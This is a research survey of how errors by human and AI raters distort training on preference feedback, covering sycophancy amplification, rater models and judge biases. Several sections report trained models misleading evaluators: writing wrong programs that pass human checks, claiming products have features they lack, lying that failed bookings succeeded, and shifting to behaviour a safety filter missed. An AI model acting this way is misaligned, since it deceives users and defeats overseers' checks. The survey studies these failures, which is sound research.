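Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* how training on human feedback can increase sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. The standard form of training rewards high scores and penalises drifting from the original model. Done perfectly, it multiplies the original model's probability of each answer by exp(s·r), where r is the learned reward and s is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(s·r) among the original model's answers.

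We can apply this to the padded answers. Suppose 10% of the original model's answers are like B and the rest are like A. Reward models with plenty of labels would put B 0.5 above A if they learned from the rater who likes length, and 0.2 below A if they learned from the rater with 30% random slips. The share of padded answers then changes as follows:

| Strength of optimisation s | Length bonus | 30% random slips |
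|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 8% |
| 4 | 45% | 5% |
| 10 | 94% | 1.5% |

Random rater errors slow the improvement, but more optimisation still removes padding from the model's answers. If raters consistently favour longer answers, more optimisation adds padding until it fills the model's answers. A bias that affected one answer in ten when people supplied the labels ends up affecting nearly all of the model's answers.

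The effect also depends on the original model. If it never pads its answers, training has no padding to amplify, and the same holds for agreeing with false claims. Comparing average rewards can also miss the danger. Shapira and colleagues show that correct answers can score higher on average while a few sycophantic ones score extremely high, and strong optimisation will favour those few. In their experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and this changed the trained model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

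#### Evaluators who can be misled

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human evaluators. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements.

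| | Stories, reward model made for the task | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All judgements that were wrong, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
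| All judgements that were wrong, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The models hardly became more accurate. In the first column, the evaluators' error rate rose above one half, where extra labels make things worse. The evaluators had the same skills and spent as much time as before, so the change came from the outputs. A simulated rater with a fixed error rate can't reproduce this increase.

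Later work has undermined part of the result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model saw no story, so it could reward arguments only for how convincing they sounded. The original study's first author told them that this reflected the limited information human judges had in earlier work, but the original paper had not mentioned this.

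Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, full stories, a newer language model and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluation. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that these experiments show how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

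The programming result is less exposed to this criticism, although the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems. It is also the most relevant result here, because Wen and colleagues trained the model with a simulated rater. A pilot study had shown that people check a program with about two simple tests, so the simulated rater approved any program that passed the two easiest tests. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, almost as well as people's correlated with each other (0.63). The trained model wrote wrong programs that passed evaluators' own tests, and its wrong programs were harder to read. Training with a simulation of one human shortcut therefore produced a model that exploited the same shortcut in real people.

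#### Approval before the outcome is known

Some rater errors come from asking for the rating too early. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A simulated rater, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and rated the advice. The team also measured each shopper's true benefit: 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

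When the simulated shopper rated the advice before learning whether the purchase met the requirement, ratings rose during training while the true benefit fell below zero, so shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to say that products had features they lacked, such as an 8K screen. When the simulated shopper rated the advice after learning whether the purchase met the requirement, both ratings and true benefit rose.

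The team then tried both chatbots on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios:

| Chatbot trained on | Rating straight away (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | True benefit | Buyers' regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People's immediate ratings barely distinguished the chatbot that misled them from the one that helped them. Collecting more of those ratings would have shown only which chatbot pleased people more at the time. The human results therefore support the simulation's main finding, but the test was small and artificial. The experimenters told participants what they needed, the chatbots' replies were written in advance, and the ten scenarios covered few kinds of purchase. Participants also judged only the finished chatbots, so the study doesn't show how far training on people's own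 ratings would have pushed a chatbot toward misleading them.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found the same gap between satisfaction and honesty in this marketplace. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, but empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and half-truths all became more common.

#### A few exploitable users

Even a rare bias can do harm. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a harmful temptation such as drug use, and some approved of answers that encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged the behaviour only with them.

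If 2% of labels were wrong at random, preferences would shrink by only 4%. Here the errors all fell on conversations that the chatbot could recognise, so nearly every label on them was wrong. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change because they rarely include exploitable users.

Removing the bad labels was also difficult. In another setting, a chatbot learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues added a second language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was worse at spotting. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

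Williams and colleagues simulated all the users in this study. They say that the simulated feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting, but argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority. The experiments show that a model can learn to identify and exploit such a minority, but they don't measure how large that minority is or how often this exploitation happens in real products. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share.

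Feedback from real users has since caused a milder problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite an OpenAI account that attributes such a regression to giving short-term feedback too much weight.

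## Can we learn how real raters err, so as to simulate them correctly?

We can only partly learn how real raters err. A rater's choices depend on both what they want and how they err, and researchers can't separate the two from the choices alone. They can do so if they already know what people want in some cases, or if they assume that people usually choose well. But the standard formula for how people compare clips seems to describe their choices poorly, and people may have no settled preference on some questions.

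### One set of choices, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

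The theorem is about actions, but choosing between two answers is also an action. Consider again the rater who picks a padded 300-word answer (B) over a better 100-word answer (A) 62% of the time. At least four explanations fit:

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses | Better answer for this rater |
|---|---|---|
| Quality: A is worth 2 and B 1.5 | Mistakenly adds 0.5 for every hundred words | A |
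| Quality and length: A is worth 2.5 and B 3 | Follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with no bias | B |
| The opposite: A is worth −2.5 and B −3 | Tends to pick whichever answer they want less | A |
| Nothing: both are worth 0 | Picks B 62% of the time out of habit | Neither |

More labels can't show which explanation is right, because we can extend each one to predict the same labels on every other pair. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict everything the person does.

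We can't work out whether someone likes or dislikes long answers by choosing the simplest explanation of their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The "habit" explanation comes close to that minimum, because it copies the behaviour and sets the reward to zero. The "opposite" explanation is almost exactly as simple as the one above it, because it only adds two minus signs.

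The true explanation is probably longer than the "habit" one, because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for goods, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is longer. Their argument also requires a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language that encodes the true explanation as a single character.

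They conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that observation can't supply them. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

The human test of RIME has the same ambiguity, because we can't tell from the students' labels whether the students judged the backflips badly or wanted something different from what the experts wanted.

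A simulation that only has to produce labels can avoid the problem, because a model fitted to human choices doesn't need to separate what raters want from the errors they make. But researchers also use the true reward to grade the trained agent, so they have to decide which human choices were mistakes.

### What a few assumptions can do

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two assumptions that might resolve the ambiguity. One was that the researcher knows what people want in some tasks, and the other was that people act almost optimally.

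They simulated people walking through small mazes with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some moved optimally. Others were short-sighted, gave in to small rewards nearby, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of them also acted partly at random. A neural network learned to predict their moves from the maze and its rewards. The team then used the network in reverse to find the rewards that best explained the moves in other mazes. They scored each method by how much of the available reward an agent could earn by following the inferred rewards.

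| How the method models people | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes they are optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumes random errors, with costly errors less likely | 79.7% |
| Learns their biases from 7,000 examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Starts from optimal behaviour, then learns biases and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Learns biases and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last result shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. The method that learned from scratch predicted people's moves best. For optimal walkers, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, while no other method exceeded 64%. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. A simulated rater could likewise predict human labels well and still be built on the wrong reward.

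The other two learning methods did better on average than the fixed assumptions, but the neural network was imprecise. For optimal walkers, an exact model of their planning recovered 98% of the available reward, while the learned models recovered less than 90%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their methods also assume that people have the same biases in similar tasks, which the researchers call a strong assumption.

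Researchers have no known reward against which to check real raters' judgments, so the closest substitute is to ask raters questions with known answers. This works for programming, as in the study by Wen and colleagues, because researchers can check which programs are wrong. But people may make different mistakes on questions that nobody can check, and developers need human preferences most for those questions.

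### What a wrong rater model costs

Nobody will have a perfect model of human raters, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one reassuring result, both about learning from people's actions rather than from comparisons.

Even a tiny error in the model of a person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. In one example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ represents their preference, from near 0 for low numbers to near 1 for high ones. This person wants low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. If the learning algorithm's model leaves out this quirk and the only observed choice is 1, the algorithm infers that θ is near 1 when it is really near 0. The interval can be as narrow as we like, so a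 model that is almost exactly right can still lead to the worst possible inference.

This requires the quirk to fall exactly where the data are, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they prove that the average damage is limited:

average of (θ̂ − θ*)² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here θ̂ is the inferred parameter and θ* the true one. D is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's predictions are from the person's real behaviour. The constant c depends on how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. If c is 1 and D is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2. Halving D halves the limit on the squared error.

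The condition is roughly that if an action becomes less likely as a reward rises, it can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates this condition, because going up is best when a reward is small or large but not in between.

They also tested the idea on ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the assumed model came closer to the players' real behaviour.

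The formula limits the error in the learned reward but not the harm that training on it can cause. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify small differences between the learned and true rewards. Strong optimisation can amplify them too, as it did in the padding example.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. When the learning algorithm treated these systematic biases as random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the people's behaviour entirely. But when it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, it often still did much better than when it assumed noise. A simulated rater may therefore be useful even if the strength of its bias is not exactly right, as long as the kind of bias is.

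Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make behaviour more informative if the algorithm models the bias correctly. In one test, a simulated driver had one of four possible sets of preferences. A far-sighted driver merged between two cars whichever set they had, so the behaviour revealed almost nothing about their preferences. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching this driver reduced the uncertainty by about half, which is about as much as ruling out two of the four sets would.

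Noise can help for the same reason. An oracle's choices don't show how much better one output is, but a Bradley–Terry rater picks the better output more often as the difference grows, so repeated choices reveal the size of the difference. A training method that models human faults correctly could therefore learn more from people than from an oracle. However, Chan and colleagues used only simulated people and gave the algorithm the correct model of their biases, which nobody has for real raters.

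### Total reward or regret

The standard rater model may assume the wrong kind of judgement as well as the wrong amount of noise. Like the usual Bradley–Terry model for clips, B-Pref's SimTeacher adds up the rewards within each clip and compares the totals. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compared this with a model based on regret, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

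If every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [total reward in the clip + V(end)]

V is the most reward that an agent could still earn from a given position. The chance of preferring clip A then follows the usual S-shaped curve, with regret in place of reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[regret(B) − regret(A)]))

We can compare the two models using rewards from the driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025). The reward is −1 for each move, +1 for collecting a coin and +50 for reaching the goal. Suppose the car starts five moves from the goal, so the most it can earn is 45. Each clip shows three moves.

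| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| What the car does | Drives away from the goal and collects two coins | Drives straight towards the goal |
| Total reward | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Most it can still earn | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (−1 + 42) = 4 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

A rater who judges by total reward picks A 88% of the time, while one who judges by regret picks B 98% of the time.

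Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences in a task where actions had deterministic outcomes. Regret described these preferences better than total reward did, and reward functions learned using regret were better aligned with people. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a simple case where the total-reward model, which is the standard one, seems wrong. Two clips each earn −2, so a rater who compares total reward would have no preference, but a rater who compares regret would prefer one of them, and the paper predicts that most readers would prefer it too.

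Regret could also explain why people had preferences between maze clips that the oracle rated equal. No choice of SimTeacher's five settings could reproduce those preferences, because both clips have a total reward of zero. A simulated rater that judged by regret would also need V. Researchers can calculate V in small tasks, but in larger ones they would have to estimate it.

The task that Knox and colleagues used can't show whether people care about the quality of an agent's decisions or about how much its prospects improved. Judging by either gives the same answer when outcomes are certain, but the answers can differ when luck is involved. If a driver takes a foolish gamble and wins, for example, the decision was bad but the driver's prospects improved.

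So far, the differences between these rater models matter mostly for robots and games. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that the differences disappear in most preference training for language models because it compares single answers. They could reappear when raters compare long conversations or tasks with many steps.

### Training people to fit the formula

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues approached the problem from the other side and tried to make people judge more like the formula. They tested three ways of doing this, aiming at either total reward or regret:

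- Showing people each clip's total reward or regret brought their choices close to the chosen formula. This was only a proof of concept, because it requires the true reward.
- Training people to follow one formula also worked well. But when people had to apply their training to a new task, it had no effect for one of the formulas, perhaps because the process was too tiring.
- Changing only the question that people answered helped in some cases, but the effect was significant only for certain formulas in certain settings.

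This approach avoids some of the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because the researchers choose how people should turn their wants into choices instead of having to infer it. If the approach worked reliably, it would also make a simulation based on the formula more realistic.

But people may care about things the reward leaves out, such as the clumsy movements that volunteers seemed to dislike in *Residual Reward Models*. Training people to ignore such things would make their labels easier to model, but the labels would then reflect less of what those people wanted.

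### What raters expect of the agent

The regret model assumes the rater imagines the best possible behaviour after the clip ends. A rater who expects the agent to make mistakes might choose differently. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that might swerve.

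They therefore replace the best possible behaviour in the regret model with the behaviour the rater expects from the trained agent. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that if the rater misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, the agent's expected return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on future rewards. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 10δ.

In a small simulated world with cliffs, the rater's belief about the agent's reliability mattered most when the agent was reliable. An agent that always took the action it intended earned 7.9 after training on labels from a rater who expected this, but 3.5 if the rater expected it to act at random half the time. When the agent did act at random half the time, it earned −7.4 with labels from a rater who expected this and −8.5 with labels from a rater who expected no random actions. Accurate beliefs weren't always best,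 since an agent that acted at random 10% of the time did best with labels from a rater who expected no random actions.

Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices. One group watched a self-driving car handle traffic safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. All three groups then compared clips of faster and more cautious driving, all of it legal. After exclusions, each group had 46 people.

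People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than people who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence.

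People who saw the crash also described the car's abilities less favourably, which suggests their beliefs had changed. But watching a crash might also make someone care more about safety, and we can't separate the two effects using the choices alone.

In either case, people gave different labels to the same kinds of clips because of something they had seen earlier. SimTeacher can't reproduce this effect, because it has no memory. The effect could matter when people label an agent's behaviour throughout training, because they watch it improve and may come to expect more of it.

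### Labels that express no settled preference

Every rater model so far assumes that the person has a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels express none. They looked at 44 cases in the PRISM dataset where a person had rated the same chatbot answer more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

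The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real opinion and answered because the task required it. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 cases were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The 44 cases show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, because the team selected them for being inconsistent.

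Wording can have a similar effect. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person gave a score of 100 to a request for help disabling a reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

These inconsistencies don't simply cancel out. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half took part, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% may combine both sets of changes, in which case the effect of removing inconsistent raters is smaller.

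The measure of consistency is also questionable, because it compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme with how much they vary in general. Someone who draws careful distinctions within a theme can therefore look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such raters would improve the reward model.

A simulated rater could imitate the three "Hello" ratings by adding a lot of noise to a true reward of 53. A researcher would then judge training methods by how well they recovered the 53, even though that number may not reflect anything the person wants.

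A single true reward can also be misleading when raters have firm views. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI answers about mental health. The reliability of their ratings was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested they had different but coherent priorities, such as safety or keeping the person engaged. A simulation could give each psychiatrist a separate reward, but the researcher would still have to choose whose reward to use for grading. An average of the three might be a compromise that none of them would accept.

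One defence of the single reward is that an unstable preference can still be a preference. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a reward about 1.1 higher than B's, and a model can reasonably learn that difference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this defence for many constructed preferences, but not when there is no opinion to measure or when the choice depends on irrelevant wording.

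A better defence is that the true reward in a simulation can serve as a known target for testing whether a method recovers a preference despite certain errors, even if that reward doesn't describe anyone. This is a sensible test for the many tasks with clear differences in quality, where Ghafouri and colleagues agree that people probably have stable preferences. Researchers could extend it to non-attitudes by giving both answers the same true reward and making the labels depend on wording or position. A good method would then learn no preference between the answers.

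To make such a test realistic, researchers would need to know which questions people have no opinion on. They could find out by asking some questions twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the questions would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. But repeating questions wouldn't reveal a rater who consistently misunderstands the task, such as someone who takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the researchers mean informative.

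## How do the errors of AI raters differ from those the benchmarks simulate?

AI raters are often more consistent than the simulated raters in B-Pref, but they have biases that B-Pref leaves out. Different AI models also tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their votes removes less error than combining the votes of independent raters would.

When an AI model supplies the labels for real training, developers don't have to simulate it, because they can give it the actual pairs and record its choices. They need to check whether those choices match what people want, since an AI rater could be free of noise and still prefer the wrong answers. They can't check this with a model of human noise, because such a model adds errors to a true reward that is right by definition.

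AI raters make it easier to separate random errors from systematic ones, because an AI model can start afresh with each request, while a person who sees the same pair twice may remember it. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each prompt to their raters twice, and then again with one detail changed. In most of their tests the detail was irrelevant, and they measured bias as the share of verdicts that changed when the detail changed, minus the share that changed when the same prompt was repeated. If a rater changes 4% of its verdicts on a repeat and 19% when the two answers swap places, the order accounts for about 15 percentage points.

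| Fault | B-Pref's version | In AI raters | Does asking the same rater again help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency on close pairs | Stochastic | Yes, but often mild | Yes |
| Slips on any pair | Mistake | Mostly when software misreads the verdict | Not if the software stays the same |
| Short-sightedness | Myopic | When the rater sees only part of the behaviour | No |
| Ties | Equal | Yes, at rates that depend heavily on the model | No |
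| Missing labels | Skip | Refusals, unreadable verdicts, "unsure" | Sometimes |
| Sensitivity to order | None | Yes, though less in the newest models | Only if the answers swap places |
| Sensitivity to wording | None | Yes | Only with different wording |
| Preference for its own or similar models' answers | None | Yes, but smaller than early studies suggested | No |
| Errors shared between raters | None | Yes | No, and asking other models helps little |

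### Randomness and slips

AI raters sometimes give different verdicts on the same pair of answers, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four raters ten times on the same pairs of chatbot answers. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%.

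These changes look more like the errors of B-Pref's Stochastic rater than those of its Mistake rater. Gemini changed its verdict on only about one comparison in eight, but on those it did so about 40% of the time. If changes at the same overall rate had been spread evenly across comparisons, as the Mistake rater's errors are, they would have affected at least a fifth of the comparisons over ten runs.

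Repeating Gemini's ratings never changed which chatbots ranked highest. Switching to a different rater affected the rankings much more. Gemini and the two Sonnet models put 18% to 29% of chatbot pairs in opposite orders, although Ayyagari warns that a length limit cut off some of the answers they judged.

The closest equivalent to a person pressing the wrong button is the software misreading the rater's reply. To save money, some programs read only the first token. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that raters sometimes open with the letter for one answer and then reason their way to the other, on up to 5.5% of pairs. Three Qwen3 models didn't open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Forcing a verdict from the first token on those pairs returned whichever answer was listed first, so this kind of error is systematic.

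Contradictions between a rater's verdicts are the best evidence that some of the error is random. A rater that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has produced a cycle, and no ranking fits all three choices. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked AI raters to compare every pair within sets of four answers. Depending on the rater, between 5% and 9% of the sets contained a cycle. The figure was 5.0% for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

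By comparison, B-Pref's Mistake rater would produce a cycle in about 25% of sets of four if it reversed 10% of its choices. To produce one in 5% to 9% of sets, it would have to reverse only 2% to 3% of its choices. The true rate of random errors could be higher if they fall mostly on close pairs, because reversing two neighbours in a ranking gives another consistent ranking and no cycle.

Cycles can also come from a consistent bias. If a rater always picks the answer it sees first, and the pairs arrive as A–B, B–C and C–A, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Liu and colleagues attribute the cycles mainly to random error, but this follows from their model of the noise. A rater that always prefers the longer answer produces no cycles, so a low rate of cycles doesn't show that a rater is right.

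### Ties, missing labels and short-sightedness

How often an AI rater calls a tie can depend more on the model than on the answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) dropped Falcon 40B from its panel partly because the model called a tie 88.5% of the time, compared with an average of 3.4% for the models that were kept.

Developers may also discard ties. In the vision-language experiment described below, the rater could reply that it was unsure or saw no difference, and the researchers left those pairs out of training. B-Pref's Skip rater instead leaves out pairs in which neither clip is any good. Discarding ties loses information that seemed to help the agent in B-Pref.

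In the same experiment, the AI rater compared single images instead of clips, so it judged as B-Pref's Myopic rater would if only the last step counted. This short-sightedness came from how the researchers asked the question, and a rater that saw whole clips might not have it.

### Order, wording and irrelevant details

Many AI raters favour an answer because of its position, a bias that SimTeacher does not simulate. When Awuni and colleagues showed four older families of open-weight models each pair of answers in both orders, the preferred answer changed on 55.4% of pairs. For Gemma 2, it changed on 78.8%.

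Random errors alone can't explain rates this high. Suppose a rater chooses answer A with probability q, whatever the order. The chance that two independent verdicts on the same pair disagree is 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 50%. A rater whose verdicts disagree more often than that must be responding to the order.

Newer models seem to have less position bias. The five language models from 2026 that Lukassen and colleagues tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. But *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping two summaries reversed 24% of verdicts for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. These models are older and had to choose a winner even if the summaries were equally good, which may explain much of the difference. The measured bias also depends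 on how the verdict is read. Villuri and colleagues found that reading only the first token changed it by as much as 42 points, while the rater's accuracy usually changed by less than one point.

A rater can be consistent and still have a strong position bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most stable of Ayyagari's four raters. In *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict on 908 pairs of summaries depended on their order. It picked whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first for only one. Repeating the question in the same order would not have revealed this bias.

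Showing an AI rater each pair in both orders reveals which verdicts to distrust. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) checked four AI raters against reference answers. Verdicts that changed with the order were right 47% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing, while those that stayed the same were right 60% to 69% of the time. The usual remedy is to count a changed verdict as a tie, which removes the bias towards one position but also discards any useful information in the rater's verdicts on that pair.

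Rewording a request can also change an AI rater's verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two raters on ten questions, using two versions of the request that meant the same thing and repeating each version twenty times. The majority verdict differed between versions in 5 of the 20 pairings of rater and question. The test was small, but *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording the request lowered agreement on all four of its tasks across 25 raters, even after allowing for how often each rater disagreed with itself.

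AI raters can also fail to apply the criteria they are given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for grading answers about health, which should have reversed every verdict, but only 17% of the verdicts on Gemma's answers and 32% of those on Llama's changed. A developer who carefully describes what people want therefore can't assume that the rater will follow the description.

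Details within the answers can mislead a rater too. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text and cost far less than ordinary language models. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Part of this drop may be reasonable, because the answers were solutions to maths and science questions, and people might also dislike a fearful or angry explanation. Several of the models also sided with an answer because the prompt said that most people preferred it, which is harder to defend. Models whose stated probabilities matched their accuracy were no less prone to such biases.

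### Does a model prefer its own answers?

Early studies found that AI models often voted for their own answers even when those answers were worse. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a simpler explanation for most of this. If a model answered a question wrongly, the question is probably hard for that model, so the model will also struggle to judge other answers.

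One test for self-preference replaces the rater's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. If the rater favours the replacement just as often, it isn't favouring itself. On 20 maths questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54%, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama-3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers an average of 31%, slightly less than it gave other models' wrong answers.

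Across all the experiments the researchers repeated, uncertainty explained about 90% of the apparent self-preference, but some remained, particularly in the larger Qwen models. For open-ended questions, they used other AI models to decide which answer was worse, so errors those models share with the rater could affect the result.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether AI raters prefer answers from their own model family. They compared how much support the same answers got from raters in that family and from other raters, and found that all four families favoured their own, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. A simpler comparison had made Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

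Familiarity may explain part of the rater's preference for answers from its own family. Word for word, those answers were about twice as predictable to the rater, and accounting for this reduced the preference by 61%. The researchers report an association and don't claim that predictability causes the preference.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the material being rated. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated their own and one another's choices. Seven of the ten gave their own choices higher scores on average. The researchers found no overall self-preference after they adjusted for the quality of the choices and excluded two raters that gave almost everything the same scores.

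The bias returned when the choices were labelled. Choices labelled "your own selection" scored about 4.9 out of 7, and those labelled as another language model's scored about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. Developers can avoid this bias by not telling the rater where an answer came from.

### Shared errors and voting

Adding raters is a good remedy for errors that are independent. Suppose five raters are each right on 70% of pairs. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

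0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.84

If all five raters are wrong on the same pairs, their majority vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single rater.

AI raters' errors are somewhere between independent and identical. Suppose one pair in five contains a trap, such as a fluent but wrong answer. Each rater is right on 10% of these pairs and 85% of the others, so each is right on 70% overall. The table shows how often a majority vote would be right.

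| Number of raters | Independent errors | Shared traps | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% | 70% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 80% | 70% |

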